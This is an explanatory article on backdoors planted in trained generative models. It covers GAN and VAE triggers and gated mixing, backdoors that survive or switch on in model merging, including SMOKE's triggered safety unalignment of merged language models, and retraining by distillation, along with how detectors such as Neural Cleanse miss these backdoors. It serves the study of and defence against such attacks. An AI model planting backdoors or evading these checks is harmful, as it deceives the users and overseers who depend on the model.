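# Backdoors added to trained generative models without their training data

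## What is a backdoored generator, and who could make one?

A generative model is a computer model that has learned from examples to produce new images, sounds or text of the same kind. A backdoored generative model behaves as its users expect until it receives a particular input, the trigger, and then produces something an attacker chose beforehand. Security researchers first studied backdoors in classifiers, the models that sort inputs into categories, and turned to generative models around 2020. *The Devil is in the GAN* (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021) then showed that someone who has the trained model but not its training data can add a backdoor and pass the model on.

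### Generators and their inputs

A generator is a function G that takes an input z and returns an output G(z). Much of the early research concerned generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, z is called the latent input and is a list of random numbers, 100 in a small model and 512 in a large one, each drawn from the normal distribution, the bell curve centred on zero. The output is usually an image. In the standard design, G adds no randomness of its own, so the same z always gives the same image, and getting a different image requires drawing a new z.

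Training a GAN takes two neural networks. The generator makes images from random z. The discriminator receives some of these images along with real ones from a training set, and for each it outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of how likely the image is to be real. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police. Both networks train on one quantity, which the discriminator's updates push up and the generator's push down:

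E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image, D(x) is the discriminator's estimate for it, and E stands for an average over many draws. If the contest reaches its balance point, the generator's images follow the same distribution as the training images. For example, a generator of handwritten digits produces sevens about as often as they appear in the training set, and in as many styles. Users then need only the generator, but anyone running this training needs a set of real images, because the formula contains x.

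Kingma and Welling (2013) obtained a similar function in a different way with the variational autoencoder (VAE), introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. An encoder network maps each training image to a distribution over latent values, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from a value sampled from that distribution. *From the Expectation Maximisation Algorithm to Autoencoded Variational Bayes* (2020) explains that training balances a reconstruction error against a regularising term, which pulls these distributions towards a standard normal distribution. Because of that term, a user can set the encoder aside, draw z from the standard normal distribution and feed it to the decoder, which then serves as a generator.

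Text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion take two inputs, a written prompt and a field of random noise. The model removes the noise a little at a time, guided by the prompt at each step, until an image remains. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) describes a design that runs these steps on a compressed version of the image, then uses a decoder to turn the result into pixels. The noise comes from a seed, a whole number that sets the computer's random number generator (Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues, *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, 2025). Anyone who knows the seed and the software can reproduce the noise exactly, and the same is true of the latent input of a GAN.

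### The two aims of the attacker

Rawat and colleagues define a backdoor by two requirements on the altered generator, G*. The attacker first picks a trigger distribution over inputs and a target distribution over outputs. In the simplest case, each is a single point. In the paper's running example, the generator draws handwritten digits, the trigger is one particular input, z, and the target is a cartoon of a devil's face.

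The first requirement is fidelity, which means that G*(z) must follow the target distribution when z comes from the trigger distribution. For a single trigger and a single target image, the target distortion measures fidelity as the squared distance between the image G* produces and the image the attacker wanted. The second requirement is stealth, which means that G*(z) must follow the distribution of the normal data when z comes from the distribution users ordinarily sample. Researchers commonly check stealth with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a group of generated images is from a group of real ones, so a lower score is better.

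Backdoors in classifiers differ from those in generators because they cause a wrong label from a fixed list. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) describes the usual method, in which the attacker adds a small pattern to many training images and labels them all as one target class, so the classifier learns to associate the pattern with that class. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) reports that in BadNets, an early demonstration, simple pixel patterns made classifiers misread stop signs more than 90% of the time.

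The hidden output of a backdoored generator can be any image that the network is able to form, or a whole second family of images, rather than a wrong label. Checking a generator is also harder than checking a classifier, because no z has a correct image to compare against. The owner of a classifier can count its errors on test images with known labels, but the owner of a generator can only compare outputs in bulk. The trigger in a GAN is a list of numbers that may look like any other random list, so it may be harder to spot than a sticker on a photograph.

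### Who could plant one

The method for classifiers works because each training image comes with a label. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) considered an attacker who adds a few poisoned samples to a training set and has no access to the learning system. A plain GAN is much harder for such an attacker to backdoor because its training set contains only images. Nothing in it specifies which z should produce which image, so the attacker has nothing to attach a trigger to.

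Rawat and colleagues tried mixing p target images into n clean training images. A well-trained GAN should reproduce this mixture, so when the user draws z at random, a share p/(p + n) of the outputs should be target images. They needed a share of at least 10% to reproduce the target with reasonable fidelity, but at that level stealth was poor and training became unstable. With 60,000 clean digits, a 10% share requires almost 6,700 devil's faces, and a user who generates twenty images should expect to see about two of them.

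That figure is for GANs. For diffusion models, *TooBad* (2026) claims a working backdoor at an "ultra-low" poison rate, but attacks on these models have tended to change more than the data. Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, engineered the diffusion process during training. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, claim that every existing backdoor attack on a generative model assumes access to or control over the training process, because the attacks either alter the loss function (the quantity that training minimises) or need matched pairs of inputs and outputs. This claim fits language models poorly. Mohus and colleagues themselves cite a result by Souly and colleagues that roughly 250 documents can manipulate a language model's behaviour regardless of its size. A document can contain both a trigger phrase and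 its continuation, so it supplies the pairing that an image alone lacks.

An attacker who can change only an image generator's training data can still manipulate its output in other ways. Mohus and colleagues change how often two features occur together without changing how often each occurs. Suppose half the faces in a training set wear glasses and half smile, independently, so each of the four combinations makes up 25%. The attacker edits images until 35% of the faces have both features, 35% have neither, 15% have only glasses, and 15% have only a smile. Half the faces still wear glasses and half still smile, but the correlation between the features has risen from 0 to 0.4. In tests on two generators, they shifted such associations without noticeably worsening FID. This can harm anyone who relies on the statistics of the output, but it is not a backdoor, because it has no trigger and affects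 all users alike.

An attacker who controls the training can teach a generator to link a trigger to a target output. *BAAAN* (Salem, Sautter and colleagues, 2020) does this for GANs by adding a second discriminator. The trigger is a change to a single number in the latent input. During training, the generator receives both ordinary and triggered inputs. One discriminator compares the ordinary outputs with real images of the normal kind, and the other compares the triggered outputs with real images of the target kind. The generator's score is the unweighted average of its success against the two. Because both discriminators learn from real images, the attacker needs two collections, one for each kind of output.

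BAAAN worked well in Salem and colleagues' own tests. On three standard image sets (digits, small photographs and celebrity faces), the backdoored GANs reached FIDs of 4.4, 8.7 and 5.5 on ordinary inputs, about 1% worse than a clean GAN on the digits and slightly better on the other two. The target need not resemble the normal data. Salem and colleagues also trained a generator of small photographs that produced handwritten digits when given the trigger, and its FID on ordinary inputs was only 1.6% higher than a clean model's. Rawat and colleagues got a worse result when they applied BAAAN to their own digit GAN, whose FID rose from 7.68 to 9.71. The two groups used different GAN designs, which may account for the gap. Rawat and colleagues mainly object that the two-discriminator scheme suits only GANs, requires delicate handling, and cannot corrupt a model that somebody else has already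 trained.

Rawat and colleagues propose TrAIL (training with adversarial loss) for an attacker who controls training. It keeps the ordinary training procedure and adds a loss term that penalizes the distance between the output on the trigger and the target. TrAIL needs no extra discriminator, and it also works for VAEs. If the target is a single image, the attacker needs only that image instead of a second collection. But the ordinary part of the loss is still the GAN formula, which uses training examples x, so TrAIL requires the full training set and the computing power to train from scratch.

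Training a generative model can be expensive. StyleGAN, a GAN that produces high-resolution faces, reportedly took more than 41 days to train on a single high-end graphics processor. This expense leads people to download trained models instead of training their own, which exposes them to backdoors. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Levacher (2021) pointed to the public "zoos" from which anyone can download trained GANs, and expected that most users would come to rely on third parties they have no reason to trust. *BadBlocks* (2025) assumes a similar threat for newer models, in which an attacker uploads a backdoored diffusion model to a public platform and claims it is benign.

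An attacker can download a clean generator from the same zoos. They will have neither its training images nor its discriminator, but they can generate as many ordinary outputs as they like and use these in place of the data. Rawat and colleagues describe three attacks that require neither the original data nor the original training algorithm: attaching a malicious generator to the clean one, retraining a copy of the clean one, or adding new parameters to it. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) lists a data-free method for text-to-image models, EvilEdit, which plants a backdoor by editing a small number of parameters, without any training. Possible attackers therefore extend well beyond the few organisations that can train a large model.

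### Where a trigger can sit

Whatever the route, the two aims constrain each other. Rawat and colleagues state the constraint as Proposition 1, which has two parts.

A generator is a function that returns one output for each input, so the set of triggers must be at least as large as the set of targets. For example, a single trigger z can produce only one devil's face, so an attacker who wants an unlimited number of different faces needs an unlimited set of triggers.

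The other part applies when the targets never occur in the normal data. An ordinary draw of z must then have zero probability of landing on a trigger. Suppose one ordinary draw in a thousand landed on a trigger. Fidelity requires every trigger to produce a target image, so one ordinary output in a thousand would be a devil's face. The normal data contain no devil's faces, so the outputs would not follow the distribution of the normal data, and the backdoor would fail the stealth requirement. The same argument applies to any probability above zero.

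A trigger can have probability zero and still be a possible input. Under a continuous distribution such as the normal, every individual point has probability zero, and so do some infinite sets of points. For example, there are infinitely many lists of 100 numbers whose first 50 entries are exactly zero, but if each number is drawn from a normal distribution, the probability of getting such a list is zero. A trigger can therefore be surrounded by ordinary inputs and still satisfy the proposition.

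When the targets do resemble normal outputs, this second part no longer applies, so the attacker has more freedom over where to put the triggers. Rawat and colleagues mention two such cases, a generator of anonymised records whose hidden outputs contain real personal information and a generator of de-biased data that can be made to favour one group. The proposition's conditions are necessary, but meeting them does not guarantee that a real network will satisfy either aim.

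### What the attacker can do afterwards

If ordinary use never reaches the trigger, the harm depends on what the attacker can still influence once the victim has installed the model.

An attacker who fully controls z can produce the target output on demand. An insider has this control, and users of a carelessly designed web service may have it too. *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models* (Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi, 2019) describes online image generators that accept input from visitors, directly or indirectly, and save and share the results. An attacker could use a backdoor in such a generator to make an offensive picture appear on the owner's site. Control over part of z may be enough, depending on the trigger. BAAAN's trigger is a single number in z, so the attacker would need to control only that entry.

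Knowing the random seed gives an attacker a weaker but still useful position. If the attacker can predict that the victim's software will eventually draw a certain z, a trigger at that z will fire without further action. Rawat and colleagues note that the attacker can make this more likely by releasing the model with demonstration code that sets the random number generator to a chosen state. A victim who runs that code unchanged will draw the z that the attacker expects. Aiken and colleagues argue that backdoors in diffusion models that rely on the seed "have little practical value" because attackers cannot reach the seed on a victim's machine.

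That objection may be too quick. A trigger among the ordinary inputs meets the zero-probability condition of Proposition 1 only because the normal distribution is continuous, and real tools draw their noise from a limited set of seeds. In a study of prompt theft, Mächtle and colleagues found popular image tools that choose their seed from only 100,000 values, and others whose random number generator uses only 32 bits of the seed, which leaves about 4.3 billion. A tool with 100,000 seeds can start from at most 100,000 different fields of noise. If one of those seeds produces the trigger, and the tool picks a new seed at random for every image, a user who generates 100,000 images has a 63% chance of setting off the backdoor by accident. With 4.3 billion seeds, the same user's chance is about 1 in 43,000. The objection therefore holds for tools with good random number generation but fails for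 the worst of those in current use.

An attacker who neither controls nor knows the input noise can only wait for the trigger to occur by chance, and under Proposition 1 it never will. Aiken and colleagues therefore design a different attack, in which the model produces subtly bad images from ordinary noise at a rate the attacker sets. The aim is to contaminate training data that a victim generates with the model. This attack is not strictly stealthy, because bad outputs appear in ordinary use.

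Rawat and colleagues take another view of this last case, arguing that the "sheer possibility" of a bad output can damage the owner. They expect that a chief compliance officer who learned that the company's generator could produce illegal or offensive images would shut it down at once. The company might then have to show that no such image was in the data it had made with the model, and scrap its products if it could not.

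This is a prediction about how companies behave, and the paper offers no case, survey or legal analysis to support it. It also fits poorly with the rest of the argument, because the stealthier the backdoor is, the less likely it is that any target image reached the company's data. If the backdoor satisfied Proposition 1 exactly, the compliance officer would have very good reason to say that none had.

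Clean generators can produce bad outputs too. Pasquini and colleagues searched untampered GANs for latent inputs that would reproduce pictures quite unlike the training data. They found close matches, and in almost every setting, all of the inputs they found passed statistical tests for ordinary random draws. If a model counted as backdoored whenever it could produce a bad output, many clean models would also count.

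Rawat and colleagues could reply that generators differ in how closely they can reproduce a given target. Their clean digit generator could not draw the devil's face, and the nearest output their search found was at a squared distance of 820.64 from it. The same kind of search on a copy they had retrained to carry the backdoor came within 0.0021, an almost perfect match. Pasquini and colleagues had more success with clean models, partly because they used other targets and, in their best cases, longer latent inputs. A planted target is therefore different from the odd outputs that a clean generator can produce, and a company would have reason to treat it differently.

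Still, a backdoor can harm a reputation only if people find out about it, so the claim is best read as one about disclosure. An attacker who has lost all access to the victim's systems still has the trigger numbers and can publish them. Anyone with a copy of the same model could then enter them and see the picture.

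## Can a clean generator be mixed with a malicious one?

An attacker who has downloaded a clean generator can make a second one that produces the target output, and then mix the two. Mixing can mean running both generators and blending their outputs, choosing one or the other depending on the input, or averaging the two models' parameters (the numbers set during training) to make a single new network. Blending outputs fails. Choosing by input works perfectly but leaves an obvious mark in the model's structure. People who build on published models often average parameters, so the person doing this kind of mixing is usually the victim.

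### Blending the outputs

Let G be the clean generator, T the malicious one, and w a fixed weight between 0 and 1. The blended generator is

G*(z) = (1 − w)G(z) + wT(z)

Suppose the malicious image has weight w = 0.1, and a pixel has brightness 0.2 in the clean image and 0.9 in the malicious one. The blended pixel is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27. The same blending happens on every input, so a faint copy of the target spoils every ordinary image, and no input produces the target itself.

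Changing w does not solve the problem. If the target is a single image t and the trigger is z*, the target distortion is (1 − w)² times the squared distance between G(z*) and t. The expected distortion is w² times the average squared distance between ordinary outputs and t. The attacker wants both to be near zero, but the first requires w close to 1 and the second requires w close to 0.

Rawat and colleagues drew a million ordinary outputs from the previous section's clean digit generator, and the nearest was at a squared distance of 1,820 from the devil's face. With w at 0.1, a blend would therefore have an expected distortion of about 18 or more, and a target distortion of about 1,470 or more if the trigger were an ordinary draw. With w at 0.5, both would be at least 455.

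### Choosing between the generators

The attacker therefore needs a weight that depends on the input:

G*(z) = (1 − w(z))G(z) + w(z)T(z), where w(z) = 1 if z is a trigger and 0 otherwise

This is gated mixing, which Rawat and colleagues call a computation bypass. The pixel in the example is now 0.9 on the trigger and 0.2 on every other input.

The gate meets both of the attacker's aims exactly. On a trigger, it outputs whatever T produces, and if T is a stored copy of the target image, the target distortion is zero. On any other input, it outputs the same thing as the clean generator. If ordinary draws have zero probability of landing on a trigger, as Proposition 1 requires for targets unlike the normal data, the expected distortion is also zero and the FID does not change.

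An ordinary neural network cannot quite match the gate when the trigger lies among the ordinary inputs. Such a network is continuous, so a small enough change in z makes only a small change in the image. If it produces a devil's face at the trigger, it must also produce something close to a devil's face at inputs very near the trigger, and a user has some chance, however tiny, of sampling one of those. The gate avoids this because its output jumps from one generator to the other.

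The attack needs none of G's training data because the attacker uses G as a finished component and does not change its parameters. To hide a family of outputs instead of one picture, the attacker must train T on examples of that family, but these examples need not come from G's training data.

Anyone with white-box access can see the gate. A model's computation graph records its operations and how results pass between them. In a typical GAN generator, the graph is a chain of standard layers. The gated version adds a second path, a test on z, and a switch that selects one of the two paths' results. Rawat and colleagues class the attack as naive because even a basic inspection of the model's structure would reveal it. But a recipient who doesn't look at the graph would get no warning, because every image they generate would be normal.

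Someone who can use the model only through an API, an online interface that accepts requests and returns outputs, cannot inspect the graph. They can test outputs, but no number of ordinary draws will reveal the gate. Rawat and colleagues describe the attack in this setting as "extremely simple and virtually undetectable". However, a malicious API operator can also swap the model or tamper with a single reply, so the backdoor adds little to their power. The gate is a more serious concern when an honest company hosts a model it got from somebody else. The company can inspect the graph, and its customers depend on it to do so.

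An attacker who must hand over the whole model would prefer to get the same behaviour without the extra path. The other two attacks by Rawat and colleagues aim to do this.

### Averaging the parameters

Model merging also produces a single network without a second path, but it does not blend the outputs of the original models. For example, let f(z) = v·ReLU(uz), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. One model has u = 1 and v = 1, so its output at z = 1 is 1. Another has u = −1 and v = −1, so its output at z = 1 is 0. The average of the two outputs is 0.5. Averaging the parameters gives u = 0 and v = 0, so the merged model outputs 0 for every input and behaves like neither original.

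Merging is useful in practice because people apply it to models with a common ancestor. They start from several copies of one base model, each of which somebody has fine-tuned (trained further) for a different task. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, write the merged parameters as

θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁(θ₁ − θ_base) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ_base) + …

Each difference in brackets is called a task vector, and each λ is a weight that the person merging the models chooses. Suppose a parameter is 0.50 in the base model, 0.60 in one copy and 0.48 in another. If both weights are 0.3, a common choice, the merged value is 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.524.

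The attacker has much less control here than with a gate. They publish one fine-tuned copy and hope somebody includes it in a merge. They do not know which other copies the victim will use or which weights the victim will choose.

### Backdoors that survive a merge

Ordinary backdoors lose most of their effect when a victim merges the backdoored model with others. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. They merged six copies, each fine-tuned for a different image-recognition task. One copy had a BadNets backdoor triggered by a small patch. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the patch worked on every image before the merge and on about 5% afterwards.

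The cause is the weight λ on the attacker's copy. Zhang and colleagues tracked CLIP's features, the list of numbers it computes for an image before comparing it with the class names. As λ fell from 1 to 0, the features of a patched image moved gradually from the target class back to where the image's real content would put them. At a typical merging weight, the patch no longer moved them far enough toward the target class. Merging these large models, which have a common ancestor, therefore produced something closer to a blend than merging did in the toy network above, where averaging destroyed everything.

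BadMerging makes the patch work at both ends of this range. Zhang and colleagues first searched for a patch that made the unmodified base model choose the target class, so that the patch would work when λ is 0. They then fine-tuned a copy to respond to the same patch, so that it would also work when λ is 1. During fine-tuning, they used blends of the base model's and the copy's features to make the patch work at values in between. The table gives the percentage of patched CIFAR-100 images that were classified as the target class. Task arithmetic uses the same weight for every copy, TIES first removes small or conflicting changes, and AdaMerging learns separate weights from unlabelled images.

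| Attack | Before merging | Task arithmetic | TIES | AdaMerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Optimised patch only | 0.5 | 18.2 | 52.3 | 23.2 |
| Backdoor training only | 100 | 21.8 | 5.2 | 7.9 |
| Full BadMerging | 100 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 99.5 |

The merged model's average accuracy on clean images was 76.4% with the backdoor and 76.5% without it. The attacker could also target a class from somebody else's task. A backdoored copy trained on CIFAR-100 made the merged model mistake other traffic signs for stop signs in 93% to 99% of cases, although the copy trained on traffic signs was clean.

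Part of this success comes from a weakness in the public base model. The optimised patch already worked on 96% of CIFAR-100 images when task arithmetic was used to merge only clean copies for the other tasks. Adding a clean CIFAR-100 copy to the merge reduced the rate to 18%, while adding the backdoored copy instead gave 98%. The backdoor therefore mainly preserves a weakness that clean fine-tuning would have largely removed.

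BadMerging assumes that the attacker can fine-tune all of a model's parameters, which takes a lot of computation for large models. Many people instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, that can adjust the model only in limited ways. *LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that BadMerging's success rate on a larger CLIP model fell from 98.6% to between 47% and 59% when the attacker used LoRA, and attributes the drop to the small size of the change that LoRA makes.

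Their remedy is to train one clean adapter and one malicious adapter, then exaggerate the difference between their parameters. If a parameter is 0.50 in the clean adapter and 0.52 in the malicious one, multiplying the difference by five gives an uploaded value of 0.60. In merges of six models, this raised the success rate to between 95% and 100% for three merging methods. With AdaMerging, it rose only to between 71% and 90%, perhaps because that method learns a separate weight for each model. Multiplying all the malicious parameters instead of the difference reduced the success rate to below 0.1% once the factor reached three.

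In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) named this difference between a backdoored copy and a clean copy a backdoor vector. They ran a harsher test, in which the victim merges one backdoored CLIP copy with nine clean copies trained for the same task, giving each of the ten a weight of 0.1. BadMerging's success rate averaged 27% on CIFAR-100 and 84% on ImageNet-100, another image set. Zhang and colleagues had reported rates above 90% for merges of same-task models, so the attack seems more sensitive to the set-up than their results suggest.

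Pawlak and colleagues then strengthened the attack. They subtracted each of several clean copies from the backdoored one and kept only the parameters where all the differences had the same sign. They added these differences together to make a new backdoor vector, which raised the success rates to 97% and almost 100%. It also raised the success rate of a plain BadNets patch from under 1% to 12% and 29%, though these rates varied widely between runs.

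### Defences for merged classifiers

Merging weakens ordinary backdoors, so a defender might merge models to counter them. Pawlak and colleagues cite Arora and colleagues, who found that merging several backdoored models can cancel their backdoors. Defenders can rely on this only to a limited extent, because the stronger attacks were designed to withstand merging.

Zhang and colleagues tested four existing defences, and none of them stopped BadMerging. One of these, Neural Cleanse, checks whether an unusually small patch can make a model predict a particular class, and flags the model if its anomaly score exceeds 2. The backdoored models scored 1.2 on average. Yin and colleagues' own attack scored between 0.83 and 1.57, and a second detector, Scale-up, also missed it. Yin and colleagues also plotted the parameters of 60 clean and 20 malicious models in three dimensions and saw no separation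 between the two groups. This plot is weak evidence of stealth, because reducing millions of parameters to three dimensions can hide differences that a purpose-built detector would find.

Pawlak and colleagues propose a defence in which the defender plants a simple backdoor in a model, such as one triggered by a white square, computes its backdoor vector and subtracts that vector from the merged model. This should also weaken an unknown backdoor if different backdoors change the parameters in similar ways. With the white square, BadMerging's success rate fell from 27% to 21% on CIFAR-100 and from 84% to 67% on ImageNet-100, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than half a percentage point. The strengthened attack still succeeded 95% of the time on CIFAR-100 and nearly always on ImageNet-100. These figures show only a modest reduction, although Pawlak and colleagues describe the defence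 as effective even against unknown backdoors.

### Backdoors that a merge switches on

Merging language models can also activate a backdoor that did not work before. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called SMOKE that does this. The attacker publishes a model that refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger. After a victim merges it with other models fine-tuned from the same base, the merged model still refuses most harmful requests that lack the trigger but complies with those that contain it. On its own, the published model does not meet the definition of a backdoored model, because no trigger brings out the hidden behaviour.

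The attack makes a model that only barely refuses requests containing the trigger, so that merging can tip it into complying. Suppose a score measured how firmly a model refuses these requests, and the model complied once the score fell below 0. A normal model might score 5 and the attacker's 0.1. A merge that lowered the score by 1 would make the attacker's model comply, while the normal model would still refuse. Because the attacker doesn't know the victim's other models, Chen and colleagues simulated merges during training. They added artificial parameter changes, chosen to make the backdoor hard to activate, and trained the model to respond unsafely to the trigger when those changes were present but remain safe when they were absent.

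Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about this boundary that shows where a dormant backdoor must lie. The theorem assumes that some merge shifts a model across the boundary, so the evidence that real merges activate such a backdoor comes from the experiments.

Chen and colleagues tested SMOKE on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-3.5-9B, using 120 harmful requests held out of training. The published models complied with none of them. After being merged with one or two other models, they complied with 86% to 96% of requests containing the trigger. For comparison, the researchers adapted Merge Hijacking, an earlier attack on merged language models, to the same goal. Its compliance rate never exceeded 47% after merging, and it failed completely on Qwen.

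SMOKE's stealth varied across the three models. The merged Llama models complied with 8% to 18% of harmful requests even without the trigger, compared with 2.5% for merges that contained no attack. A developer who ran a standard safety test on the merged model might notice that difference. Without the trigger, the merged Qwen models complied with none of the harmful requests, so the same test would not have revealed the attack.

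The backdoor was much easier to detect after the models were merged. Chen and colleagues tested BEAT, a detector that tries to identify inputs containing a trigger, on a scale where 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect separation. It scored between 50% and 57% on the published models and between 94% and 100% on the merged ones. A platform that scans each upload separately would miss this backdoor, but a developer who scans the merged model has a good chance of catching it.

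Chen and colleagues describe an earlier attack, MergeBackdoor, in which several seemingly harmless models form a backdoored one when merged, but the attacker must control all of them. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) proposes another attack, on the safety training of merged language models. It notes that BadMerging and Merge Hijacking both rely on a visible patch or particular words in the input, which detectors can search for.

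### Merged image generators

People merge image generators too. Yin and colleagues call merging a standard practice for customising diffusion models, and *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) reports that users typically fine-tune, merge or adapt a published text-to-image model before deploying it. *DiffSafeMerge* (2026) addresses backdoors that merged diffusion models inherit from their sources, and notes that existing defences for diffusion models do not show which of several unverified sources carries the risk.

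The success rates above may not apply to generative models, because BadMerging, LoBAM and Backdoor Vectors all attack image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to extend to generative models but leave that to future work. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the input's features fall anywhere within the region of the chosen class, whereas an attack on a generator has to produce a particular picture. If merging kept only part of the attacker's change, the generator might produce a distorted or half-formed version of that picture, much like the blended images at the start of this section.

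SMOKE attacks generative models, but its target is also broad. Any compliant answer counts as a success, so the merged model does not have to reproduce a specific text.

BadMerging also depends on a trigger that already works on the clean base model. For a generator, the attacker would need an input that makes the clean model produce something close to the target, which may be possible when the target resembles the normal data. If the clean model cannot draw the target, as with the digit generator and the devil's face, the attacker would have to store the whole picture in the uploaded model's parameters, and enough of it would have to survive merging with weights that the victim chooses. The defences would also need changes. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a suspicious class, but an image generator has no classes to search.

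## How does a distilled copy do without the training data?

An attacker who wants to avoid the gate's visible second path can retrain a copy of the clean generator until it produces the target output on the trigger. The copy keeps the original's structure and differs only in its parameter values. Retraining normally requires data, but here the original generator can supply it. The attacker can draw as many latent inputs as they like and use the original's output as the correct output for each ordinary input.

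### The original as a source of examples

Knowledge distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to make small, cheap versions of large models. Aguinaldo, Chiang and colleagues (2019), in *Compressing GANs using Knowledge Distillation*, applied it to GANs. They drew random latent inputs, ran both generators on each one, and trained the student to minimise

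E[‖G_teacher(z) − G_student(z)‖²]

The double bars and the square stand for the squared distance between two images, which is the sum of the squared differences at each pixel. If the teacher gives a pixel a brightness of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.6, that pixel adds 0.04.

Unlike the GAN formula, this one contains no real image x. It is also easier to train on, because a finished generator assigns one fixed image to every z. In ordinary GAN training, nothing specifies which image belongs to which z, and the discriminator's standard keeps changing. *TinyGAN* (Chang and Lu, 2020) used such fixed pairs to compress BigGAN, a large generator of photographs in 1,000 classes. Chang and Lu collected 3,000 pairs of latent input and output image per class, and found that 1,000 per class already gave good results. Their student had one sixteenth of BigGAN's parameters, and they saw none of the instability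 they had met when training a small GAN from scratch.

Distilling a GAN without its training data is easier than distilling a classifier, because a GAN's inputs are random numbers and anyone who publishes the model has to tell users how to draw them. A classifier's inputs are photographs or recordings, and drawing random pixels won't produce a realistic photograph.

Generators are harder to distill than classifiers in another respect. A classifier's teacher returns a probability for each class, such as 0.80 for cat, 0.15 for lynx and 0.05 for dog, and the smaller numbers show the student which classes resemble each other. According to *GAN Compression* (2020), a generator usually returns one fixed image without probabilities, so the paper's method also matches the student's internal features to the teacher's. The lack of probabilities matters most when the student is much smaller than the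 teacher, whereas an attacker's copy is the same size as the original and can start from the same parameters.

### Stealth plus λ times fidelity

Rawat and colleagues call their version of this method retraining with distillation (ReD). The attacker keeps the original generator G fixed and retrains a copy, G*, to minimise

E[‖G*(z) − G(z)‖²] + λ‖G*(z_trigger) − x_target‖²

The first term, the stealth loss, is the expected distortion, which is the average squared distance between the copy's output and the original's on ordinary inputs. The second term, the fidelity loss, is the target distortion, and the positive number λ sets its weight. At λ = 10, for example, the attacker would accept up to 10 more units of stealth loss to reduce the fidelity loss by 1.

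If the copy starts with the original's parameters, the stealth loss is zero at first and the fidelity loss is large. Training therefore begins by adjusting the parameters only to bring the output on the trigger closer to the target. Once these adjustments begin to disturb ordinary images, the stealth loss rises and pushes the parameters towards values that disturb them less. Training settles where reducing one loss term further would increase the other by at least as much.

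ReD therefore directly minimises two of the measures Rawat and colleagues use to judge it. A low expected distortion on new random inputs still shows that the copy imitates the original on inputs not used in training. FID is a more independent check because it is not used in training.

TrAIL, the attack for someone who controls the original training, uses the same two-part objective but with the ordinary GAN or VAE loss as its stealth term. If that term is replaced with imitation of G, the attacker doesn't need the training images, the discriminator, or any knowledge of how the original developer trained the model. The resulting objective therefore works for both a GAN's generator and a VAE's decoder.

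The attacker still needs material for the target. To hide a single picture, the attacker needs only that picture. Hiding a whole family of outputs requires the attacker's own data set, as with the gate, because the attacker averages the fidelity loss over many triggers and needs a target image for each. Rawat and colleagues got these target images from a second generator, which they had trained on pictures of clothing. The copy then had two teachers, the original for ordinary inputs and the clothing generator for triggers.

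### When the two terms conflict

A toy example shows why the objective can fail. Suppose the original generator takes one number and returns it unchanged, so G(z) = z. The copy has a single parameter, θ, and returns θz. Ordinary inputs follow the standard normal distribution, the trigger is 2, and the attacker wants the output 6.

On ordinary inputs, the copy's error is (θ − 1)z. The average of z² is 1 under the standard normal distribution, so the stealth loss is (θ − 1)². On the trigger, the copy returns 2θ, so the fidelity loss is (2θ − 6)². The attacker minimises

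(θ − 1)² + λ(2θ − 6)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

θ = (1 + 12λ)/(1 + 4λ)

When λ is 0, this gives θ = 1, a perfect copy with no backdoor. As λ grows, θ approaches 3, which gives the intended output on the trigger but triples every other output. The table shows three values in between.

| λ | θ | Output on the trigger | Target distortion | Expected distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.57 | 3.14 | 8.16 | 0.33 |
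| 1 | 2.60 | 5.20 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 10 | 2.95 | 5.90 | 0.01 | 3.81 |

At λ = 1, the copy misses the target by 0.8 and multiplies every ordinary output by 2.6. Let e be the error on the trigger and r the square root of the expected distortion. No choice of λ makes both e and r small, because e + 2r equals 4 for every λ. Blending two generators with a fixed weight had the same problem, because a single number controlled both the error on the trigger and the distortion of ordinary outputs.

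Now suppose the copy has a second feature, h(z), which responds only near the trigger. It equals 1 at z = 2, falls in a straight line to 0 at 1.99 and 2.01, and is 0 everywhere else. The copy returns θz + c·h(z), and the attacker can adjust both θ and c. With θ = 1 and c = 4, the output on the trigger is 2 + 4 = 6, and the copy still matches the original on every input outside the interval from 1.99 to 2.01.

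Only about one ordinary draw in 900 falls inside the interval. The expected distortion is about 0.006 and the target distortion is 0, so the total loss at λ = 1 is about 0.006, compared with 3.2 for the copy with one parameter. Making the interval ten times narrower would reduce the expected distortion about tenfold. The conflict is almost gone, but some of it remains as long as the copy is continuous.

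A network needs only a few units to form such a feature, and three ReLU units are enough to build h in this example. The latent input of a real GAN also leaves much more room around a trigger than a single number does. Two random lists of 100 normally distributed numbers are typically about 14 apart, and almost no pair is closer than 9. A feature could therefore respond to every input within a distance of several units from a randomly drawn trigger and still almost never respond in ordinary use.

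### Spare capacity

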